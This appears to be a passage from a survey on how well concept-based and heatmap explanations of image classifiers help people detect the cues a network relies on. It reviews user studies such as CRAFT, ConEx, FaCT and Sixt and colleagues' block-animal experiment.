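*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure this ability in any type of explainer. If it is right, the explanations may contain the information even when people don't notice it.

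CRAFT provides a third comparison. Fel and colleagues tested it on Colin and colleagues' three prediction tasks and report a significant improvement in two. They used the same procedure as for the heatmap methods, so this is a fairer test than asking people which explanation they prefer. But CRAFT shows crops, importance scores and heatmaps together, so the gain may not come from the concepts alone. Several researchers worked on both projects.

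### Attributes without a heatmap for comparison

Other studies compare concepts from different methods or test whether people can recognise them. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses the same kind of prediction task to compare its concepts with those of CRAFT and ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering image segments. It draws all the concepts as boxes so differences in display don't affect the result. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates. They also described the concepts in one or two words, which tested whether different people gave them similar names. Neither task would work with an ordinary heatmap, because it has no concepts to match or name.

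*FaCT* (2025) tests the same concepts with and without heatmaps. Its 38 participants judged how interpretable each concept was from the ten images that activated it most, and nobody saw both versions of a concept. This design can show whether seeing the region makes a concept easier to understand, but not whether people can then predict what the network will do.

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) showed mock-up explanations to users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. These users have a practical reason to ask about beaks. The study can show what birders want from an explanation, but because it used mock-ups, it can't show whether a real explanation would reveal that a network relies on colour.

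Sixt and colleagues tested almost exactly that with their animals made of blocks. They biased the training data so that a network would also use colour, then changed one property at a time to measure its influence. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour and 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. They then asked 240 people to decide which properties were relevant to the network. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations. Another saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's prediction changed. A third saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's output.

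The sorted images worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some properties more accurately. So explanations that could in principle separate colour from shape were sometimes no better than sorted images. The experiment didn't include heatmaps. Adding a heatmap group would test the beak case directly, because the blocks' colour and shape share the same pixels and the researchers know how much the network relies on each.
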